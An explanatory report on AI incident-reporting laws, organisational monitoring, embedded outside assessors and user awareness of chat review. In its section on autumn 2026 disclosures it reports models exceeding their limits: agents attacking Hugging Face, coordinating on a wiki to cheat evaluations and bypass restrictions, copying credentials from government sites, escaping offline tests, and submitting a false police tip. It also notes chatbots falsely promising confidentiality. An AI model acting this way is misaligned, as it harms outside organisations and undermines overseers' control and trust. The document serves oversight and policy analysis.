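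California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers of "frontier" models, defined by the very large amount of computation used in training, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

The definition is narrow. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, lists harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Loss of control or theft of a model also counts if it results in death or injury. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside an evaluation meant to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk.

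New York's RAISE Act uses nearly the same definition but sets a much shorter deadline. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) highlights the deadline as a marked departure from California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services can add rules, so some details may still change. A new office in that department will receive the incident reports and publish annual AI safety reports from 2028, according to a summary of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

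The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components in medical devices. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how each system performs throughout its life, a form of production monitoring that the Act calls post-market monitoring. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to national authorities. The high-risk rules usually don't cover general chatbots, and in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone most of them from August 2026 to December 2027.

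The other set covers the most capable general-purpose models, those the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". Article 55 requires their providers to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, gives a deadline of 15 days, or two days for the most severe cases. These deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice.

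| Rules | Usual deadline | Urgent cases | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to people | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to people | January 1, 2027 |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | 15 days | Two days for the most severe | August 2025, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |
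| EU, high-risk systems | 15 days | Two days for a widespread breach or disrupted infrastructure, ten for a death | December 2027 for most |

The EU definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Unlike the main parts of the American definitions, it could cover serious harm to a single patient from bad medical advice.

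SB 53 exempts incident reports to the authorities from California's public records law, according to the text published by the law firm Sidley, so the public may not see them. The state can share a report with the governor, the legislature or the federal government. Secrecy may encourage companies to be frank, but it also keeps other developers from learning about a fault that their own models may share.

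### The disclosures of autumn 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a series of cases in which their models had acted on outside websites in unintended ways. The cases occurred during training, evaluations and internal use rather than while serving customers, but this made little difference to the websites' owners.

The best-known case was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI first disclosed its models' role on July 21, according to a letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026). In another case, OpenAI's agents spent about two months using a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board, where they shared tips on cheating in evaluations. But SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in September that it had not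 made this case public. Nolan writes that OpenAI confirmed the events only after Reuters reported them.

The difference came from how OpenAI classified the two cases. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* explains that the company treated the Hugging Face attack as a traditional security incident and disclosed it the next day. It treated the wiki case as misalignment (a model not doing what its developers intended), and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases. How a company classifies an incident could therefore determine whether anyone outside hears about it.

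On September 16, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which commits the company to tracking, investigating and disclosing cases of misalignment. It came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. An analyst quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) called the framework a step in the right direction but noted that the process was still internal and voluntary.

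The companies found more cases when they searched their old records. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed past training runs and found in mid-August that its models had accessed four Australian government websites without permission in June. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, reports that in the most serious case a model copied internal files and login credentials from a Medicare statistics service. OpenAI said no individual patient records were taken from any of the agencies.

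The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes a large-scale search in which the company found that four models had reached the open internet from tests that were supposed to be offline. Searches like this can find actions that nobody thought to look for at the time.

*OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that Transluce, an independent research lab, also found a failed attempt to hack a US Department of Education website, apparently by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI disclosed that its models had used public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau in unexpected ways. It found no sign that they had accessed private data, and said most of the activity it had reviewed was routine research.

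Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes smaller incidents in which Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data or got around the limits of one of its tools. The company judged the impact minimal and notified each government agency involved. It did not name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

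Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18 the model filled in a form on the Philadelphia police department's website for unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. The website had marked it as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to the police.

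### Whether the laws would have required these reports

The American laws would probably not have applied to these cases, even if New York's had already been in force. Nobody died or was injured, and none of the damage came close to a catastrophe. The rule on deception might have covered some of the agents' behaviour, but only if that behaviour had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Much of it also took place during evaluations. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States "wouldn't actually cover these events".

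European law is less clear. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but it is unclear how far this exemption applies when a test affects somebody else's website. Claude Haiku 4.5 was already on the market when it sent the false tip, but a tip that ended up in a spam folder is unlikely to count as serious harm.

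Deadlines would have helped in some of these cases. OpenAI knew about the Australian activity in mid-August but told the first two agencies on September 10 and the last on September 24. A 15-day deadline would have moved those warnings up to the end of August, and a 72-hour deadline to within days of the discovery. But the American laws require reports to state authorities, so the agencies would have needed a separate right to be notified.

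No reporting deadline would have helped the Philadelphia police while Anthropic was unaware of the tip. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that finds incidents late, or never looks for them, can meet every deadline. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that the RAISE Act gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting. They propose making reports less burdensome to file and setting common standards for what counts as an incident. They also want reporting duties to extend beyond the original developer because of open-weight models.

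Companies can fairly argue against reporting every unexpected action, because models take a vast number of actions and most of the unexpected ones are harmless. An agency that received a report on each would have the same problem as OpenAI's reviewers, who face too many false alarms. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, therefore treats how to sort incident reports as one of California's main decisions. But it concludes that the state must also make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

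A rule could avoid much of that flood by focusing on what the model did instead of how much damage followed. It could require developers to report any case in which a model enters somebody else's system without permission or sends false information to a public authority, and to tell the affected organisation at the same time. This would cover the Medicare files and the false murder tip but not an agent that only reads public census data. It would also cover near misses, which may be the only warning before irreversible harm. OpenAI has promised Australia a taskforce of independent local experts, which is due to propose better reporting rules before the end of 2026.

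## What an organisation needs for the loop to work

A regulator receives an incident report only if somebody at the company notices a problem and follows it up. Naveed and colleagues found that software now does most of the observing and detecting, but people still do much of the setting up of monitors, investigating of alerts and responding to them. Accurate detection achieves little unless somebody is responsible for the alert, understands its context and can act on it. For example, OpenAI released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts. It also banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account months before the attack but did not tell the police, although some employees reportedly wanted to.

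### Logs that investigators can open

Many teams now keep logs, but fewer grade what is in them. LangChain, which sells tools for building and monitoring agents, received 1,340 responses to the survey for its *State of Agent Engineering* (2025). About 89% of respondents could trace what their agents did in some way, but only about 37% ran evaluations on live traffic. LangChain's audience is probably more interested in monitoring than most companies are, so the figures for companies in general may be lower.

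A log is also of little use if the investigator can't open it, as Anthropic's engineers found when they looked into complaints about Claude. Hospitals have a partial solution called "break the glass", which lets a clinician open a restricted record in an emergency by giving a reason. Somebody checks afterwards whether the reason was good. An AI company could give an investigator short-term access to one conversation in the same way.

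The pharmacy chain can test its arrangements by picking a random complaint from last week and timing how long the person on duty takes to find the exchange, the instructions in force at the time and the model version. If that takes three days, investigations are likely to start about three days late.

### An owner and a plan for every alarm

Rao and colleagues note the lack of a plan for what to do after an anomaly. They also report that people at NIST's workshops asked who is responsible for fixing incidents and where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

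*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stanford Health Care, a hospital system in California, plans its monitoring. For each AI system, staff write down what they will measure, when they will review it, who must act if a number changes and what that person should do. The plans cover whether the system is running properly, whether its output is accurate and whether it still benefits clinicians and patients.

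Stanford's ChatEHR system lets staff ask a language model about a patient's medical record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (2026) reports that 1,075 people completed the training to use it and held 23,000 sessions in the first three months after launch. Standard benchmarks proved inadequate for monitoring these open-ended conversations. Users most often asked for a summary, and the hospital estimated that summaries contained an average of 0.73 invented statements and 1.60 other inaccuracies each.

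An alarm that went off at every error would therefore go off all day, so the plan has to name someone with clinical training to decide which errors matter. Stanford's papers describe one well-resourced hospital and do not compare it with a similar hospital without such plans, so they can't show how much harm the plans prevent.

Under such a plan, the pharmacy chain's chief pharmacist might have to switch off questions about medicines within an hour if dangerous answers exceed 1% in any week. A deputy would do it if the chief pharmacist hadn't replied within 15 minutes. The chain can check the plan by sending a test alarm at 2 a.m. on a Sunday.

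### Authority to stop a release

Whoever owns an alarm also needs the power to act on it. Participants at NIST's workshops described a "move fast and break things" attitude even in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, and said companies have few requirements or incentives to worry about harm to people.

This pressure can distort a decision even when everyone is honest. Suppose a week's delay would cost the pharmacy $200,000 and releasing a faulty assistant would cost $5 million, counting the harm to customers. Delay is worthwhile if the chance of a serious fault is above

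200,000 / 5,000,000 = 4%

A tester whose doubts turn out to be right one time in ten should therefore be able to stop the release. But a product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date loses money if the release is delayed, and may never hear about any harm the release causes. The manager will therefore want much stronger evidence than the company should require.

Aircraft carriers deal with the same conflict by letting nearly everyone stop flight operations. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) report in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* that even the most junior sailor on the flight deck has the authority, and the duty, to suspend flying without asking a superior. The navy does not punish a sailor who turns out to be wrong. A software company could let any member of the monitoring staff pause a release for a day, and require a senior manager to give written reasons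 for restarting it sooner.

An organisation can check whether this authority is real by looking at how often anyone has used it. If a company has shipped 50 versions in a year and nobody has delayed one over safety, either all 50 looked safe or the staff don't believe they are allowed to object. A practice rollback will at least show whether the person on duty has the necessary passwords.

### Enough people to read the flags

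*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and studied 20 deployments through interviews. It found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. But participants at NIST's workshops said that qualified people were hard to hire and existing staff hard to train. One warned that a shortage of experts could cause blind spots and overconfidence, since a team that doesn't know what to look for will find few problems.

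Even a small shortage of reviewer time can cause long delays. Suppose 500 flags arrive each day and each takes six minutes to review, for a total of 50 hours of work. If each reviewer can read carefully for six hours a day, eight reviewers provide 48 hours. The backlog then grows by 20 flags a day, or about 600 in a month.

Having just enough reviewers isn't sufficient either, because flags arrive unevenly. In the simplest queueing model, which has one reviewer and random arrivals, the average wait is

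wait = review time × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. With six-minute reviews, a flag waits 24 minutes on average if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and nearly two hours at 95%. A larger team waits less because any free reviewer can take the next flag, but delays still rise steeply as spare time disappears. A manager who cuts staff until nobody is ever idle will therefore slow down the response to urgent cases. The age of the oldest unread flag is a simple measure of whether a team is large enough.

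Budgets limit the number of reviewers. Participants told NIST that monitoring long agent tasks and any process that needed a person were especially expensive. Some vendors said they could build better monitoring only if customers agreed to pay for it. Paperwork adds to the cost. One participant complained that getting a field study approved or a new employee started could take months, even for studies exempt from the rules on research with human subjects.

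A survey of US hospitals suggests that money affects how much they check their models. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals. Of the 65% that used predictive models, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to have done this testing. The data are from 2023 and cover models that predict outcomes such as a patient's risk of getting worse, so the figures for language models may differ.

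### Alarm fatigue

People who hear too many false alarms respond more slowly or stop responding, a problem known as alarm fatigue. The best measurements come from hospitals. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive-care patients over 31 days. The monitors produced more than 2.5 million alarms, of which 187 per bed per day were audible. Experts reviewed 12,671 alarms that had signalled abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false.

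Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) used video to time how quickly 36 nurses at a children's hospital responded to alarms. On an ordinary ward, 99% of alarms required no action. The more of these alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. The nurses may have reasonably guessed that the next alarm was false too, but that guess will delay the response to a real emergency.

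Reviewers can also miss a danger in front of them if they rarely see one. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading conversations is a different task, so the size of the effect may differ. But dangerous users were even rarer in the earlier example of a detector for violent users, where they made up only about 0.1% of the users who reached human review.

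Airports address this problem by occasionally adding a picture of a fake weapon to a bag on the screener's display. A monitoring team can similarly hide invented dangerous conversations among the flagged ones. If reviewers catch 160 of 200 such test cases over several months, they are catching about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74% to 85%. The test cases must look realistic, or reviewers will learn to recognise them, and they should never trigger a call to the police.

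Adding reviewers won't cure alarm fatigue if most of the alarms are worthless. Someone should have the job of checking what each alarm has caught, then deleting or tightening those that haven't led to any action.

### The strain of disturbing material

Some reviewers spend their days reading about child abuse, suicide and murder. Most of the evidence on how this affects people comes from social media moderators. *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (2024) found moderate to severe psychological distress in more than a quarter of the moderators surveyed. Those who saw disturbing content more often were more distressed, and support from colleagues appeared to reduce the effect. A single survey can't show that the content caused the distress, but the link with exposure makes this more likely.

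In December 2024, The Guardian reported that a psychiatrist had diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 former Facebook moderators in Kenya. They were suing Facebook's parent company and its contractor, so they were probably in worse health than the average moderator. In the United States, Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to settle moderators' lawsuit over similar harm.

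Most chatbot conversations are text, which may be less shocking than video. But reviewers can't blur text as they can an image, and they have to read it closely to tell a threat from a story. A model could summarise the worst passages, but the summary might leave out the detail that shows a threat is real.

Companies can limit how long each person spends on such cases, rotate staff through other work and provide counselling that is kept confidential from managers. To find out whether this is enough, they can compare sick leave, resignations and anonymous health questionnaires between heavily exposed staff and everyone else. They should include contractors, who may do the most distressing work and have the least power to refuse it.

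### Connecting complaints to recent changes

Anthropic did not immediately connect a spike in complaints about Claude with a routing change it had made on the same day. A shared timeline would have made it easier to see that the two coincided. Staff would record every experiment and every change to the model version, instructions or judge, and software would label each complaint with its time and the versions in use.

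Simple statistics can then pick out changes worth investigating. If the pharmacy normally gets 20 complaints a day but gets 35 the day after an edit, chance alone would produce at least that many only about once in two years. In practice, complaints vary more than this because one angry post can prompt others. Comparing customers who had the new version with those who didn't is more reliable. If one customer in ten has the new version but half the complaints come from that group, the new version is the most likely cause.

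The pharmacy can test its records on old faults whose causes are known. A colleague who didn't work on those faults gets only the complaints and the timeline, and tries to identify the change that caused each one. If the colleague can't, the records won't help much with the next fault.

### Passing information between provider and deployer

Often the provider makes the change, but the deployer receives the complaints. NIST's participants asked what information providers and deployers should share with each other, and under what circumstances. Deployers also struggled to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to check new features against their own policies before switching them on.

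Providers and deployers both have reasons not to share information. Providers treat details of their models as trade secrets, and deployers may have promised their customers confidentiality. Logs can also contain personal data that a company may not legally share without consent. Participants said there was little incentive to report incidents, and one said that some parties benefit from hiding information that would be useful to society.

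A contract can set a minimum for what the provider and deployer tell each other without requiring either to hand over whole conversations. The provider could promise a list of known faults and notice before it changes a model. The deployer could promise to report serious failures with the time, the model version and an anonymised example. The pharmacy can then count how often its reference prompts reveal an unannounced change and measure how long the provider takes to send a useful answer to a report.

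### How people get used to warnings

A company can have all of this in place and still find reasons not to act. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how this happened before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its seven crew members. Rubber seals in a booster rocket joint had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape.

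Engineers had seen damage to these seals on earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any. Each time, they analysed the damage, found reasons to accept it and recorded their decision through the proper channels. Each safe return made the next case of damage look more normal. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised against flying in such cold weather, but their managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the advice.

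Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. It differs from alarm fatigue, in which people stop paying attention, because the shuttle engineers paid close attention and wrote careful justifications. On Vaughan's account, most of the engineers were following the rules, so stricter enforcement would not have saved the crew.

The same thing could happen at the pharmacy. The staff set an alarm at 1% dangerous answers. One week the rate reaches 1.3% and the staff hear of no injuries, so they raise the limit to 1.5%. Six months later the limit is 3%, and the file has a reasonable explanation for each increase. The absence of known injuries is weak evidence that the higher limit is safe, because the pharmacy rarely learns what its customers did after getting an answer.

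Vaughan's theory is easier to apply after a disaster than before one. Organisations accept small anomalies all the time, usually without harm, and some alarm limits are too strict. A practical safeguard is to give every exception an expiry date and an owner, and to plot each limit over several years. If the limits have only moved in one direction, someone from outside the team should review the reasons.

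### Whether good organisation is enough

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that seemed to have far fewer accidents than their work would suggest. These included aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), Weick and Sutcliffe list the habits they consider typical of such "high-reliability organisations". Staff treat small failures as signs of larger ones, distrust simple explanations, watch what is happening on the front line and prepare to recover from surprises. In a crisis, decisions pass to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank.

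The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. The parts of these systems interact in ways that nobody can fully foresee, which Perrow called interactive complexity. The systems are also tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in.

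Perrow argued that complexity and tight coupling make conflicting demands on an organisation, because complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled systems need central control and drilled responses. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact in new ways. Anthropic had a small example of this in 2025, when it found that an old workaround had been hiding a deeper fault.

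Both theories have weak points. The Berkeley researchers picked organisations that had already succeeded, and few companies have a navy's budget or its time for training. Perrow gave no exact measure of complexity or coupling, so it is hard to say in advance which systems his theory applies to.

Language models are complex in Perrow's sense, but how tightly coupled they are depends on how they are used. A chatbot that answers questions is fairly loosely coupled, because a person usually reads the answer and decides what to do. In the pharmacy, better habits can therefore achieve a lot. An agent that edits files, sends messages and starts other agents within seconds is much more tightly coupled, and even an excellent monitoring team may read the flag too late. The company then has to change the system itself, for instance by making the agent pause for approval before it deletes anything.

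### Protection for people who object

The habits that Weick and Sutcliffe describe depend on staff reporting bad news. A low number of reports can mean that little is going wrong or that people are afraid to report problems. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) compared eight hospital units and found higher recorded rates of medication errors in those with better leadership and working relationships. Edmondson attributed the higher rates to nurses in those units feeling safer admitting errors.

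A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge whether a company protects its critics. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

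The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three expressed fear that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts could both be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while raising a legitimate concern, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. To tell what happened, an outsider would need to know what the three shared, what the rules allowed and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by other staff. But colleagues can become more cautious without knowing any of this. If they can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are allowed,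 it is safest for them to say less.

The law gives limited protection to employees who report problems. California's SB 53 forbids large developers to retaliate against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. It also requires an anonymous internal reporting channel. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR as recipients, and most ordinary faults are too small to qualify.

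A company can make its rules clearer by stating in writing what staff may tell an evaluator and by having someone outside the management line decide disputed cases. It can also track whether people who raise concerns leave or miss promotion more often than their colleagues. If they do over several years, the promise of protection isn't working.

### Outside assessors inside the companies

Someone who depends on the company for a salary may find it hard to report that its monitoring is failing. One of NIST's participants asked how anyone could trust internal compliance checks when compliance failures were so common, and others complained that outside evaluations were often done only once. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both tried having outside assessors work inside the company.

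Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR would get employee-like access. The six team members have company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though bank examiners have legal powers and METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model design. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

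OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16. The four organisations involved were METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which tests whether models deceive their developers) and Goodfire (which studies models' inner workings).

| Assessor | Access | Main subject | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Redactions in narrow categories, no veto |
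| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, test records and monitoring records from one training run | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Whether models try to undermine their developers' controls | Redactions, and a rule that staff remarks need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
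| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Redactions, and nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states the pilot's terms openly. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted report, and Transluce can take disputes to that committee.

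Critics argue that OpenAI promised more. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman had said outside researchers would get "employee level" access, and Transluce says its access is not comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is common practice for security flaws, where early publication helps attackers, but for other faults it leaves users uninformed for longer.

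METR's first reports from inside Anthropic show that such an arrangement can leave evaluators free to publish conclusions that could embarrass the company. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

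METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that most of the evidence METR had found most informative was redacted because Anthropic said it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to take much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions on trust. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies give it free access to their models, and it needs their cooperation to do this work.

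### Whether the assessors check monitoring of live use

The first assessments OpenAI has announced mostly don't cover production monitoring. According to the announcement, they focus on models "during training and internal use". Apollo Research will examine how models behave when OpenAI's own staff use them, and Transluce will examine tests. Nobody in the first phase is assigned to check whether OpenAI notices dangerous answers to ChatGPT's users, or how well its reviewers handle threats of violence.

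METR has a broader remit at Anthropic that covers incidents and safety practices, so it could look at how the company monitors customers' conversations. But its first two publications were about how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

There is good reason to emphasise internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face arose well before the final version of a model, which is what outsiders usually test. It adds that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, including whether a company's monitors cover every deployment and how the company responds to alarming behaviour. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, likewise recommends starting with the monitoring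 of internal agents, their security controls and the alignment of models. It also calls for continuous assessments, with detailed reports at least every three months.

Those questions apply to customers' conversations too. An assessor could hide test cases among the flags, measure how many reach a reviewer, and follow a sample of real flags until someone acts or closes the case. Customers' privacy makes this harder than examining a training run, but the assessor would seldom need to read a conversation to see how long a flag had waited. OpenAI and METR recently stress-tested some of OpenAI's monitors and have provisionally agreed on another assessment.

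Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Like any other alarm, an assessor's report needs a named person who must respond by a deadline and who has the authority to hold back a release until the problem is fixed.

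## What happens when users do not know how the model is monitored

Embedded assessors see parts of a company's monitoring that users never hear about, although users supply the conversations and many of the warnings. Users may not know that people can read what they write, or that their complaints are a main way of finding faults. They may also assume the model's good behaviour is a finished feature of the product, when it depends partly on staff who keep sampling and grading its output and repairing faults after release.

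### How many users know

The best evidence is on whether users know that people may read their chats. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, surveyed 211 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least once a month. Only 39.8% had heard that a company's staff might read users' chats, compared with 75.8% who had heard that companies train models on them. However, 91.0% thought it possible that staff might read chats. The 39.8% figure has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, and the participants were paid volunteers, most with a university degree.

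Knowing that staff read chats may not change much, because nearly half of the participants were at most slightly concerned about it. Only 27% had ever removed sensitive details from a prompt.

DuckDuckGo's *Survey* asked 1,944 US adults in June 2026 about six facts, including that employees can review chats. Of these adults, 43% knew none of the six, as did a third of active AI users. DuckDuckGo gives no separate figure for awareness of human review, and it benefits from alarming results because it promotes its own private chatbot. *From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026) also found low awareness of privacy policies among 267 US users recruited through social media and personal contacts.

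Malki and colleagues' survey and DuckDuckGo's both cover only personal data, so they can't show whether people know that complaints help to find faults or that the model's behaviour needs upkeep. Reporting the side effects of medicines is a rough comparison for complaints. Patients in Britain can do this through the Yellow Card scheme, but Fortnum, Lee and colleagues (2012) surveyed about 2,000 adults and found that fewer than one in ten had heard of it.

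The evidence on upkeep is more anecdotal. When OpenAI described its human reviewers in August 2025, Al-Sibai asked in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* whether they undercut the premise of an AI system that its makers say can solve complex problems. That question rests on the assumption that the software should work without people. Gray and Suri's *Ghost Work* (2019) describes how companies encourage this assumption by presenting people's behind-the-scenes work as automatic.

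### What companies tell users

Companies disclose human review, but mostly in documents that few people read. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* describes a study of six American developers whose privacy terms filled 28 long documents. That study, *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), notes that Google's and OpenAI's policies mention people reviewing chats for training.

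In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026. All five providers reserved the right to have people read conversations, but only Gemini warned users about this in the chat interface.

According to OpenAI's help page, authorised staff and contractors may open chats to investigate abuse or security incidents, provide support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve the model. The company logs every access. It also asks users not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used".

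Privacy settings can give a false impression of secrecy. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), reviewers may still read chats for safety reasons after a user turns off the "Keep Activity" setting. If a user deletes a chat that someone has already reviewed, Google can keep the reviewed copy for up to three years. Google does disconnect chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. OpenAI may keep a "temporary" chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and its *Temporary Chat FAQ* says that turning off memory does not turn off safety features that draw on earlier conversations.

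Users can't reliably find out how their chats are monitored by asking the chatbot. A complaint by the Consumer Federation of America (2025) quotes therapy-style characters on Character.AI and Meta's services promising users that "everything you say to me is confidential". But the companies' terms let them use the chats for product development or marketing.

Ordinary assistants give more careful answers, but they can still be wrong. In *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (2026), researchers asked several models whether their makers train on personal data. GPT-4o said that OpenAI does so only if users opt in, while GPT-5 said that it may do so unless they opt out. Gemini 2.5 added, unprompted, that people may review some chats. In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Christakis asked five chatbots whether unpublished ideas could leak to other users. All five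 called the risk very low and then recommended precautions. DeepSeek advised users to assume that others could read anything they typed.

Neither test included a direct question about whether anyone reads the chat. A deployer can easily add that question to its reference prompts and compare the answers with its practice.

### What the law requires

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that collects personal data must tell people, concisely and in plain language, why it uses the data, on what legal basis, how long it keeps the data and who receives it. In its notice, Google relies on "legitimate interests" as its legal basis for reviewing suspicious activity and flagged chats. This basis does not require users' consent, but users may have a right to object. The UK has very similar rules.

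In *Pankki S* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company's employees are not "recipients" when they handle data on its instructions. The duty to name recipients therefore covers an outside firm that reviews chats, but not a reviewer on the company's payroll. The wider duties of fairness and transparency cover both. On these grounds, Christakis recommends a standard notice in the interface, and stresses that it would not shift responsibility for privacy onto users.

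Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has also required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The pharmacy's customers would learn from this that a machine is answering, but not that a person may read the exchange later.

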